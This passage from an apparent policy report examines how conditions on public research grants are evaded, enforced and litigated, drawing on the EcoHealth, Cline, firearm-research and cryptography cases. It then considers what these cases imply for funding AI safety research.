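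In 2025 NIH announced that it would replace foreign subawards with linked awards that it could track directly. This removes the intermediary, but NIH must still do the tracking. The missing reports in HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients* were due from organizations that NIH had funded directly.

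The penalties in this case were severe but slow. NIH ended the Wuhan subaward in August 2022. The health department (HHS) debarred the institute for ten years in September 2023, after the institute failed to contest the proposal. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and debarred it for five years in January 2025. By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, accepted an independent monitor and promised to do no more research with recombinant viruses, but HHS said the changes had come too late to be convincing. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) dealt with Daszak separately.

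### Going abroad

In the Wuhan case, public money went abroad. Scientists can also go abroad themselves, as Martin Cline did in the summer of 1980. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding a working gene to patients' cells. He had asked UCLA's ethics committee for permission in May 1979. The four outside experts it consulted all thought the experiment was premature.

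In July 1980, while the committee was still undecided, Cline treated a young woman in Jerusalem and a 16-year-old girl in Naples. UCLA turned him down the day after he finished in Naples. The Israeli hospital had approved his plan on the understanding that he would not use recombinant DNA, and he had told both patients that he would not. He used it anyway, and later said that it made the treatment more likely to work and added no risk.

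Rumors among blood researchers reached a scientist at NIH. An NIH ethicist called Cline, who denied doing the experiments. In September the agency wrote to UCLA, and in October the Los Angeles Times published the story. As in the insulin case, rumors and a reporter did more than any inspection to expose the breach.

The US government had no power to regulate medicine in Naples, but it could still choose which researchers to fund in Los Angeles. When Cline appealed against his punishment, the Departmental Appeals Board's decision *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) explained why the American rules applied. Cline had paid for the experiments with non-federal money that UCLA administered, and NIH had supported the early stages. UCLA therefore counted as the sponsor, and the rules covered all recombinant DNA research that an NIH-supported institution sponsored. UCLA had also promised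 the government that its staff would get approval before experimenting on people.

NIH withheld $162,283 from Cline's grant for research on transferring genes into mice. That grant involved no human patients and no recombinant DNA, and NIH had not yet awarded it when he went abroad. The Board nevertheless upheld the penalty, because the regulations allowed the agency to consider a scientist's earlier conduct. NIH also required its own approval, in addition to the university's, for any new study by Cline on human subjects, and other NIH institutes put conditions on his remaining grants. One adviser to the institute that withheld the money thought the punishment was too harsh.

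Cline also resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan thought the main penalty was the damage to Cline's reputation, and that this was fitting if Cline had acted to make his name. Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments.

Conditions on public grants affect only people who need those grants. In April 2016 a boy was born after a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, used mitochondrial replacement to keep him from inheriting a fatal disease. Mitochondria are small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. The technique moves the mother's main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved it, so the team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules. The public learned of the birth that September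 from the magazine *New Scientist*.

Zhang's clinic had no research grants for NIH to withhold. The main official response was a 2017 FDA letter telling him to stop marketing the technique. The FDA's powers come from statute and apply regardless of who funds the work, so the case is not strictly about a funding condition. But it does show that, for work abroad, NIH had more power over a professor who depended on grants than a regulator had over a private clinic.

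Since the end of 2015, a spending rider passed by Congress has also prevented the FDA from considering applications to create embryos with inherited genetic changes, so the agency has no way to supervise such work in the United States. Britain legalized mitochondrial replacement under license in 2015, so clinics there can offer it under a regulator's supervision.

### Redescribing the work

A researcher can also stay in the country, keep the grant and argue that the project falls outside the definition of restricted research. This is the hardest way around the conditions to identify, because an honest reading of a vague rule can look the same as a self-serving one.

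Cline had tried to get round the rules before he went abroad. Because his original plan involved recombinant DNA, it needed approval from UCLA's biosafety committee as well as its ethics committee. To avoid the biosafety review, he and his colleagues proposed to cut the DNA into fragments before putting it into patients, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan writes that this was arguably more dangerous for the patients and less likely to help them.

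A definition based on technique can also miss similar work. Cook-Deegan pointed out in 1997 that mitochondrial replacement would change what a child's descendants inherit, which was what people feared most about gene therapy. But it required no recombinant DNA, so NIH's advisory committee would not have had to review it.

Definitions based on purpose or expected results leave more room for judgment. Shortly before the Boston dispute, FDA scientists published a study in which they, too, infected mice with coronaviruses engineered to carry an Omicron spike. The agency had to follow the 2017 framework for dangerous pathogens, but it decided that the study was exempt. Zimmer and Mueller reported its explanation that the scientists had wanted to learn how the virus worked and had not been looking for ways to strengthen it. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security,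 replied that research needs review if someone could anticipate that it might enhance a dangerous virus, whatever its purpose.

Inglesby had the better argument, since the framework's test was what officials could reasonably anticipate. Researchers' curiosity doesn't make a dangerous virus any safer. But the study drew public attention only because of the controversy over Boston, and the FDA faced no known penalty for exempting itself.

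EcoHealth had also classified its own work. In May 2016 NIH staff noticed from a progress report that the coronavirus experiments might fall under the 2014 funding pause, and they gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether they did. EcoHealth answered that the hybrid viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous and offered to stop if any grew beyond certain limits. NIH accepted the answer and turned the offer into the special term on tenfold growth. Asking EcoHealth was reasonable because it knew the experiments best, but it would have lost the funding for them if it had said the pause applied.

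The tenfold rule was nevertheless a good idea. It depended only on a measurement that the laboratory was already making, not on anyone's intentions or forecasts. It failed because nobody outside the laboratory saw the measurement in time. If the data went straight to the funder, a similar rule would leave much less room to get round the condition by redescribing the work.

Outside review can help only with projects that somebody refers. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, records that the expert group under the 2017 framework reviewed only four projects in total. NIH decided that EcoHealth's work did not meet the definition and never sent it to the group. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether its staff were following their policy of referring doubtful cases. ASPR now plans to have an independent research center run a new review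 board. This may make the reviewers more independent, but they still will not learn of projects that nobody has flagged.

When researchers redescribe their work to avoid a funding condition, legislators can widen the definition. For the 1998 budget year, Congress rewrote the embryo funding ban to cover any organism derived from human reproductive or body cells "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means", according to NIH's notice *Directive on Human Embryo Research*. (Parthenogenesis is the development of an egg without fertilization.) Scientists could then no longer say that a cloned embryo was not an embryo. But the new wording did not cover stem cells already taken from an embryo, and the health department's lawyer relied on that gap a year later.

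### What getting caught costs

The government has several ways to punish a breach, and they differ enormously in size and in how much it has to prove.

| Sanction | What the government must show | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | That the grant did not allow certain costs | The amount misspent |
| Withholding the next year's money | A reasonable ground, since renewal is discretionary | The rest of that grant |
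| Debarment | That the recipient is probably not responsible enough to hold federal money | New federal grants and contracts from every agency, usually for a period of years |
| False-claims liability | That the recipient knowingly deceived the government about something that mattered to payment | Up to three times the loss, plus a penalty for each claim |

Repayment is the mildest penalty. The inspector general's auditors checked $2.6 million of EcoHealth's spending and objected to $89,171 of it, about 3 percent, including salaries above NIH's limit, unplanned bonuses, tuition and travel. EcoHealth said it had paid the money back. These problems had little to do with dangerous viruses, because cost auditors look for improper spending, and the money for a risky experiment can be spent properly.

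Withholding future money is easier for an agency to justify and hurts more. Cline's appeal failed largely because the Board would overturn a penalty only if NIH had abused its discretion, and it did not think harshness alone showed abuse. But the threat weakens as a grant nears its end, unless the scientist wants another.

Debarment is far more serious because it covers the whole government. A large university could hardly survive five years without new federal awards, so officials are reluctant to debar one. EcoHealth was a small organization with three active NIH grants, and the Wuhan institute was foreign and did not defend itself. Both cases also followed years of pressure from Congress. Even the Democratic minority on the House committee investigating the pandemic concluded in its final report that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan. These two cases are weak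 evidence that a department would readily debar Harvard or Stanford.

Enforcement can also be slow. NIH withheld Cline's money about eighteen months after he treated his patients. EcoHealth was debarred more than five years after its report was due, long after the end of the grant period in which the disputed experiment took place.

False-claims liability could be the strongest deterrent, because a laboratory worker can bring a case without waiting for the agency to act. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle a suit by a former employee, who alleged that a colleague had falsified data in federal grant applications and reports. The settlement was more than a thousand times what EcoHealth repaid, and the former employee received over $30 million of it.

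But the Duke case was about invented results, and none of the safety cases described above is known to have ended in a false-claims settlement. A false-claims case over safety would be harder to win, because the law punishes knowing deception, including reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. A scientist who had misclassified an experiment could point to the vague definition and say that other experts would have read it the same way. The July 2026 policy states that compliance is material to payment, but this would not remove that defense.

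## How strongly researchers respond: switching costs and over-caution

Few researchers face debarment or a false-claims suit, so a funding condition works mainly through what they expect to happen. Scientists want a lot of money to take up a new topic, but a vague threat to their funding can make them drop work they are already doing.

### The price of a change in direction

NIH lets scientists propose research on almost anything within its mission. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a topic the agency chooses, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these requests to estimate what it costs to change the direction of a scientist's research.

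Software compared the text of each request with each scientist's earlier publications. Two documents scored as similar if both often used the same rare terms. Myers then looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request. The average chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. More money raised that chance, but similarity to past work raised it much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the most similar 1 percent of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

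A large budget also attracts rivals, which makes it worth less to each applicant. When Myers accounted for the competition scientists would expect, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70 percent, but similarity still mattered more.

To put a price on switching, Myers compared the targeted competitions with NIH's open ones. If changing topic cost nothing, scientists would crowd into whichever competition paid better until the two paid the same. A lasting gap therefore measures the extra cost of entering the targeted one:

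c₁ − c₂ = E[w₁] − E[w₂]

Here c is the cost of entering a competition and E[w] is the award a scientist can expect from it.

Moving a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity, which is a small move, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A natural next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. Getting the virologist to work instead on a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV would take the fourfold increase.

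Targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover it.

Redirecting biomedical research may be unusually expensive, since a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so part of the premium may compensate scientists for working on topics they find unattractive rather than for the effort of learning something new. Congress pushes the premium down by asking for research on diseases that already have scientific promise and active lobbies. The estimate is also for small changes of topic, so multiplying it would not reliably give the cost of a large one.

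Prior knowledge seems to constrain physicists too. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that high-energy physicists switched topics in a pattern that kept new learning low.

A government that wanted capability researchers, who make AI models more powerful, to take up safety work would probably face the same problem. The dollar figure would probably be different, because AI researchers can often use the same computers to train a model and to test it for dangerous behavior, but many earn company salaries that a grant would have to compete with. Existing expertise would probably still matter. A specialist in training models through rewards could study how that training goes wrong without learning a new field, but would find it much harder to move into hardware security. Safety grants would therefore recruit the most people per dollar among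 researchers whose work is already close to safety and students who have not yet specialized.

Researchers could also take the money and mainly change how they describe their work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European and NIH health programs and found that strategic funding changed the funded projects more than the published research. An AI program could likewise fund many projects with "safety" in the title and get much less new safety research than the titles suggest.

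### The firearm rider

The best-known case of over-caution began with one sentence in a 1996 spending law. The National Rifle Association had lobbied for a restriction as researchers found links between access to guns and gun violence, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal spending bill contains money for gun related research* (2019). Representative Dickey accused the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of "an emotional antigun agenda". His amendment barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control", but did not mention research.

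Congress also targeted the CDC's funding for gun research. An earlier bill would have cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had reportedly spent on that research the year before. Schwartz (2019), in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, explains that the final law kept the money in the budget, but the accompanying report assigned the same amount to research on traumatic brain injury. Such a report does not bind an agency unless the law incorporates it, but the CDC could still have expected trouble from Congress if it had ignored the instruction.

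CDC officials told government auditors in 2017 that they had never read the amendment as a ban on research. They said they had held back because they had lost the money and had learned that Congress might cut more if the research continued. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* gives more weight to misreading, and says that people took the amendment as a ban although it did not prohibit research. Both explanations could be true, since outside researchers would have known less than the agency about what Congress intended.

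Congress extended the restriction to the whole health department, including NIH, in 2011, yet NIH told the same auditors that it still had a broad portfolio of research on violence, including firearm safety. The wording was essentially the same, but NIH had a far larger budget, and nobody had taken a matching sum away from it as a warning.

*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured American papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in related fields.

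| Period | Average yearly change in the share |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +18% |
| 1996–2002 | No clear change |
| 2002–2011 | −8% |
| 2011–2018 | +20% |

The share fell by more than half between 2002 and 2011. But according to an earlier count that Chien and colleagues cite, the number of papers stayed roughly level from 1999 to 2012 while the rest of science grew.

The timing only partly fits the rider. Growth stopped in 1996, but the decline began six years later. Chien and colleagues attribute the delay to publication lags and the gradual effect of lost funding. The recovery began around the time Congress extended the rider to NIH, years before dedicated money returned. Gun homicides had also fallen sharply since the early 1990s, which may have reduced interest in the subject. Unlike the stem cell studies, this one had no comparison field to separate these causes. The count also left out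 papers whose titles lacked the search terms, so it could have missed researchers who kept studying the subject but avoided the word "gun".

Differences between disciplines give the funding explanation some support. The share fell significantly in the life and social sciences, but clinical medicine, which relies more on NIH, had only a short dip that could have been due to chance.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding gun research throughout, but on different questions. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of the studies funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7 percent of those funded by the Institute. Money from another agency could keep some researchers employed without replacing the work that had stopped.

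Clarifying the rule did little to bring the research back. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the CDC and other health agencies in January 2013 to study the causes of gun violence. NIH funded a few studies, but Congress gave the CDC no dedicated money. In 2018 Congress acknowledged, in a statement accompanying a spending law, that the CDC had authority to do this research. According to KFF Health News' *CDC to be allowed to research gun violence*, many Republicans said at the time that the agency had censored itself, while advocates replied that it could not do the research without an appropriation.

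Later events mostly support the advocates. Congress provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, split equally between the CDC and NIH, and the rider stayed in the law. From 2020 to 2022, NIH awarded an average of about $33.5 million a year for research on preventing firearm injuries, and the CDC awarded about $16.3 million.

Rebuilding the field has taken more than grants. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* attributes the field's scattered data, which support only narrow studies, to the long gap. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* questions whether dedicated money will necessarily produce more researchers, because a field also needs senior people to train them. NIH has begun to pay for such training. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues called federal support "precarious" and pointed to recent proposals to eliminate it.

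### Caution without a penalty

The CDC lost money, so its retreat was only partly a chilling effect, in which researchers give up permitted work because they fear restriction or punishment. Two surveys come closer to measuring the effect of fear alone.

In August 2010 a federal judge halted all federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. The plaintiffs argued that the Obama administration's rules violated the rider on embryo research. *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* says scientists were greatly alarmed by the possibility of a complete ban. An appeals court suspended the order in September while the case continued.

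That November Aaron Levine, a policy analyst at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked 370 American stem cell scientists how the uncertainty was affecting them. Fifty were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 were shifting away from it and 44 said the uncertainty was impeding further research, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. These groups may overlap, and each is a small minority, but they reported these effects even though funding had already resumed. Levine's article, *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), also reported effects on scientists who did not work with embryonic cells. A laboratory that studies several kinds of stem cell might well postpone a comparison between them if it could lose funding for one. The survey relied on scientists' own accounts of what they were doing and did not track what they later published.

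The second survey followed a dispute in which nobody lost a grant. In July 2003 an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behavior, failed in the House by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent NIH a conservative Christian lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Republicans apologized and asked NIH to ignore the list, but NIH reviewed every grant on it and defended them all.

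Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed 82, about half of those involved. Among the survey respondents:

- 51 percent now removed potentially controversial words from their proposals. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".
- 24 percent went further. Some recast their studies, for instance by studying married couples instead of single people, but most of this group dropped a study or chose not to renew it.
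- Four people changed careers or moved because of the controversy. One of them left the country and another left academic research.

Some researchers took pride in being on the list and felt more determined to finish their work, but they also censored themselves. All but eight respondents had applied to NIH again, because they thought only federal grants could support studies as large as theirs.

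Kempner had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of events two or three years earlier. Who chose to take part may also have skewed the results, because three people declined for fear that the data might be subpoenaed, and those with the strongest grievances may have been especially keen to reply. The figures are therefore rough, but they show how little it can take to change what researchers propose.

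A funder that frightens its researchers may also end up knowing less about their work. The rewording made grants harder to find in NIH's public database, and Kempner could not use keyword searches to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen. NIH's own staff often recommended the changes.

### Why some conditions chill and others do not

These findings are compatible with Myers's because abandoning a topic is usually easier than entering a distant one. Most scientists have several related projects, and can drop the risky one and spend more time on the others. Changing a title is even easier. Pushing researchers away from a subject may therefore cost a funder very little, but it gives the funder little control over what they study next.

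The cases differ in at least five ways that could explain the responses.

| Case | Clarity of the rule | What was at risk, and for whom | Other money | Did the field accept the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA from 1976 | Detailed, though often slow to apply | Grants of the scientist, later of the institution | Some, from companies | Largely |
| Stem cells, 2001–2009 | A fixed date decided eligibility | Federal support for the project | Donors, then states | Many did not |
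| Firearm injuries from 1996 | Advocacy barred, but Congress's tolerance for research unknown | The CDC's budget | Limited | Mostly not |
| Sexual behavior from 2003 | No new rule | The researcher's future grants | Little for large studies | No |

Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, and they also differed in other ways. Clarity helps, but the CDC's behavior suggests that clear wording is not enough when people expect punishment for permitted work. In the stem cell case, some of the damage to research came from uncertainty before any rule existed. Acceptance probably matters because scientists who agree with a rule's purpose can work out what it requires in a doubtful case, while those who see it as an attack have to guess what would anger their opponents.

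The size of the penalty matters most when the person deciding does not benefit much from the research. Suppose a $200,000 study has a 2 percent chance of costing a university $10 million in other grants. The expected loss is $200,000, as much as the study brings in. A cautious administrator would turn it down, even though it is almost certainly allowed. The scientist might gladly take the risk, but when the penalty falls on the whole institution, the university decides. Heavy penalties can make people comply with a precise rule, but they make a vague rule much broader in practice by deterring research that it allows.

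### The danger for defensive research

A vague AI safety condition could therefore discourage the study of hazards. If a grant agency refused to fund any work that "could increase dangerous capabilities", a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses would have reason to worry, because its proposals would openly describe the dangers it studies. A team making models generally more capable could describe its work as improving accuracy or efficiency and attract no attention.

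In biology, NIH's 2025 suspensions used a broad definition that included protective work, such as research on antibodies against deadly viruses. In AI, a similarly broad definition could be worse for safety than having no condition. Companies that take no grants would keep building more capable models, while the academics best placed to find faults in those models would move to topics that put their funding at less risk.

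If an experiment is too dangerous, a funder should be glad when researchers abandon it without waiting for a formal refusal. But a vague threat mostly deters researchers who depend on the funder and have something else to work on, regardless of how dangerous their experiments are.

A funder can reduce this problem by listing defensive activities that it will support. Quick rulings on borderline projects would also help, as they would in pathogen research. Schwartz notes that the CDC could have asked government auditors for an advance decision on whether a particular gun study counted as advocacy. An AI agency that offered researchers similar decisions would need to avoid holding honest questions against applicants. It should also set aside money for research on hazards, since official assurances alone did little to revive firearm research.

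## Conditions on publication, and the limits set by courts

Most conditions described so far restrict experiments. A funder can also restrict what researchers publish, and in computing that may matter more, because a dangerous result can spread as text or code. The closest precedent is a dispute over cryptography, the science of secret codes, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The dispute was between academics, some with NSF grants, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

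### The dispute over Adleman's grant

In the mid-1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the most famous, RSA, at MIT in 1977, and it later protected much of the traffic on the internet. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for a National Academies panel, the NSA worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or notice the weaknesses in the codes they already had. It also worried that published theory might expose American codes, and some American encoding equipment had been in use since soon after the Second World War.

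Officials first tried to restrict publication with tools unrelated to grants. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that papers at its symposium might violate arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway. The Patent Office put secrecy orders on two inventions. One was by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, who risked two years in prison if he disclosed how his device worked. The office lifted both orders in 1978 after protests.

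Two NSA representatives also visited the NSF in May 1977, and an NSF program officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review. The NSF kept the final decision and said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that Adleman and Rivest ask it for funding instead. If they had accepted, they would have left a funder that expected them to publish their work for one that had the power to classify it.

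The NSF chose to keep funding the field and approved Adleman's grant that December, but it added conditions. Adleman had to report at once any results that might need to be classified, let the NSF review them before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. If the government classified the results, he had to help it secure all his notes and papers.

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that this wording conflicted with university policy and was unnecessary, because MIT cryptographers already sent their papers to the NSA when they sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, about a year after Inman's letter.

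### Voluntary review

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a study group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

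In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA. Nobody had to take part or obey the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge of real code systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become a first step toward a compulsory one.

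By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found security problems in two, and reached an agreement with the authors both times. That is a good record for a scheme without penalties, but the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. Wallerstein doubted that the model would work as easily in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is far larger, and no government agency has comparable expertise in it.

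### Why public cryptography spread anyway

Review did little to slow the field, and was not designed to. The NSF kept funding cryptography, the central ideas were already in print, and a mathematician who lost a grant could keep working with pencil and paper. Businesses also needed encryption as they moved their records and payments onto computers. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that companies, universities and civilian agencies were making progress "despite policy restrictions". IBM and the government's standards bureau had developed a national encryption standard with help from the NSA.

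Export law gave the government a stronger tool than funding conditions, because it applied no matter who paid for the work. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials used it to limit how academics shared research, even at open meetings inside the United States. The report also lists review clauses in grants among the continuing causes of conflict with academics.

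Security agencies may have gained more influence in the long run by paying for research than by reviewing it. The NSA began its own program of unclassified grants, which made its first award in the 1982 budget year. The cryptographer Phil Rogaway later counted who had funded papers at CRYPTO, a leading conference. According to a passage quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, a mailing-list post, the share of papers crediting the Defense Department, among those that acknowledged outside American funding, rose from under 15 percent in 2000–2010 to 65 percent in 2012–2015. These figures show who paid, but not whether anyone changed topic as a result.

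### What the government may ask for in return

The NSF and the universities settled their differences by negotiation, so no court had to decide whether Adleman's terms were lawful. Later cases give a fair idea of how one might have ruled. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the Supreme Court restated the general rule that a recipient who objects to a condition can decline the money. Under an exception called the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it never had to offer the benefit. For researchers, the most important such right is freedom of speech under the First Amendment, which also protects scientific publication.

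In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld regulations that barred federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion or advocating it, and required clinics to keep any such activity physically and financially separate. The Court reasoned that the government had only decided which services to fund, since a clinic could still say what it liked about abortion through a separate program with other money. It added that vague or overbroad funding conditions could violate the First Amendment at universities, which it called a traditional sphere of free expression.

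Four months later, in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Harold Greene, a trial judge in Washington, had to apply *Rust* to research. NIH wanted two universities to study an artificial heart under five-year contracts worth about $1.5 million each. One clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide. Stanford refused the clause, and NIH gave the contract to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object to it.

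Greene ruled for Stanford on two grounds. First, the clause bound the researchers wherever they spoke and whoever paid for the occasion, whereas the staff in *Rust* could speak freely outside the funded project. Second, the clause was vague. The officer could block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health", and Greene asked how anyone could know what that covered. A prudent scientist would publish nothing the officer had not cleared. He ordered NIH to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

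The first ground is weaker than the second. Greene wrote that the clause restricted all publishing on artificial hearts, but elsewhere in his opinion he described it as covering only the findings of this one government-funded project. Another judge could reasonably say that such a clause defines what the government is buying. Greene's ruling was also a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts.

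The condition in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) applied to whole institutions. Under the Solomon Amendment, a university loses federal money if any part of it gives military recruiters worse access than other employers. A group of law schools objected because the military then excluded openly gay people. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and left them free to criticize the military. The Court also reasoned that since Congress could order the schools to admit recruiters under its power to raise armies, it could also make access a condition of funding.

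The 2013 case concerned groups that fought HIV abroad with federal money. Congress had required each group to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups feared that this would offend some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes and force them to censor discussions they funded with their own money. The Court struck down the requirement. A second condition, which nobody challenged, already barred the groups from spending federal funds to promote prostitution. The policy requirement also limited what they could say with their own money, because an organization cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and then deny it "on its own time and dime".

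Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a condition may define the limits of the funded program but may not use the money as leverage over speech outside it. As an example of an impermissible condition, he cited a 1984 case about a federal law that barred public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials. Under that law, a station that got one percent of its budget from the government could not use the other 99 percent to express an opinion. He admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition is "hardly clear", since a government can always describe its program so that the disputed condition looks like part of it.

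### Notice and authority

Besides respecting free speech, funding conditions must be clear enough for the recipient to find out what it is agreeing to, since courts treat a grant much like a contract. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must unambiguously state the conditions it attaches to money for the states, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it expected conditions to relate to the purpose of the program. Both cases involved states, so public universities can invoke them more easily than private ones.

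An agency also needs authority from Congress, which is sometimes easy to show. Stanford argued that no statute allowed the confidentiality clause, but Greene disagreed because the health department had broad power to make contracts. The common rules for grants are stricter. Under the version reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Grants and Agreements*, current in February 2026, agencies "must not impose additional requirements" unless the rules allow it or a statute, regulation or executive order specifically requires it. A president can therefore satisfy this rule by issuing an executive order, but cannot use one to override a statute.

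The most direct recent test is *King County v. Turner*. Local governments sued over new conditions that the Trump administration had attached to grants for homelessness and transportation, including some it had already awarded. In 2025 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the conditions while the case continued. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements*, the case raises questions about whether agencies can make recipients sign certifications that expose them to false-claims suits. The July 2026 pathogen policy relies on a similar certification, so its penalties could face the same challenge.

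### The terminations of 2025

In 2025 the administration ended grants on a scale with no recent precedent. Stone (2026) reported in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* that the Education Department alone stopped awards worth more than $2 billion, "with courts often objecting".

The Supreme Court then made such cases harder to win. In August 2025, in an emergency ruling on hundreds of millions of dollars in NIH grants, it decided five to four that researchers probably had to take disputes over terminated grants to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. That court mainly awards money and normally cannot order an agency to restart a grant, and compensation years later is little help to a laboratory that has to pay its staff next month. A different five-to-four majority left in place a lower court's decision against the guidance behind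 the terminations, so researchers can still challenge a general policy in an ordinary court.

Universities have done better in court when they could show that the government was punishing them for their views. In April 2025 the administration demanded that Harvard change its governance, hiring and admissions, and froze about $2.2 billion in research funding when the university refused. A federal judge in Boston ruled in September that this was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and that officials had skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before cutting off funds. The government appealed in December. A judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary order in November that stopped the administration from using similar cuts against the University of California.

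A safety condition that dealt with the hazards of the research and applied to everyone would be much easier to defend than the demands on Harvard. But these cases also show that a university can win in court and still go months without its money.

### The proposed rule on federal grants

The rule OMB proposed in May 2026 would give agencies more of the power they claimed in 2025. An agency can now end a grant for failing to serve the program's goals only if the award terms expressly allow it. The proposal would let it end any grant that did not serve the program's goals, the agency's priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE* (2026), a response to the proposal, points out that the agency would have to give the recipient only a brief summary of its reasons, and that the recipient could not appeal.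 Agencies could also suspend an award for up to 90 days, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026).

OMB defends the changes as protection for taxpayers. Its proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), lists gain-of-function laboratories and AI tools for censoring social media among what past grants should not have paid for. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replies in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an official could block an application to punish the applicant and cite the president's priorities as the reason.

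A power like this would let an AI agency act on a danger that nobody had foreseen. It would have let the housing department, for example, end the grants for the security cameras that officials used against tenants. But a later administration could use the same wording to end research on AI safety, and scientists could not know in advance what might lose them a grant. The Federation of American Scientists expects some to stop applying.

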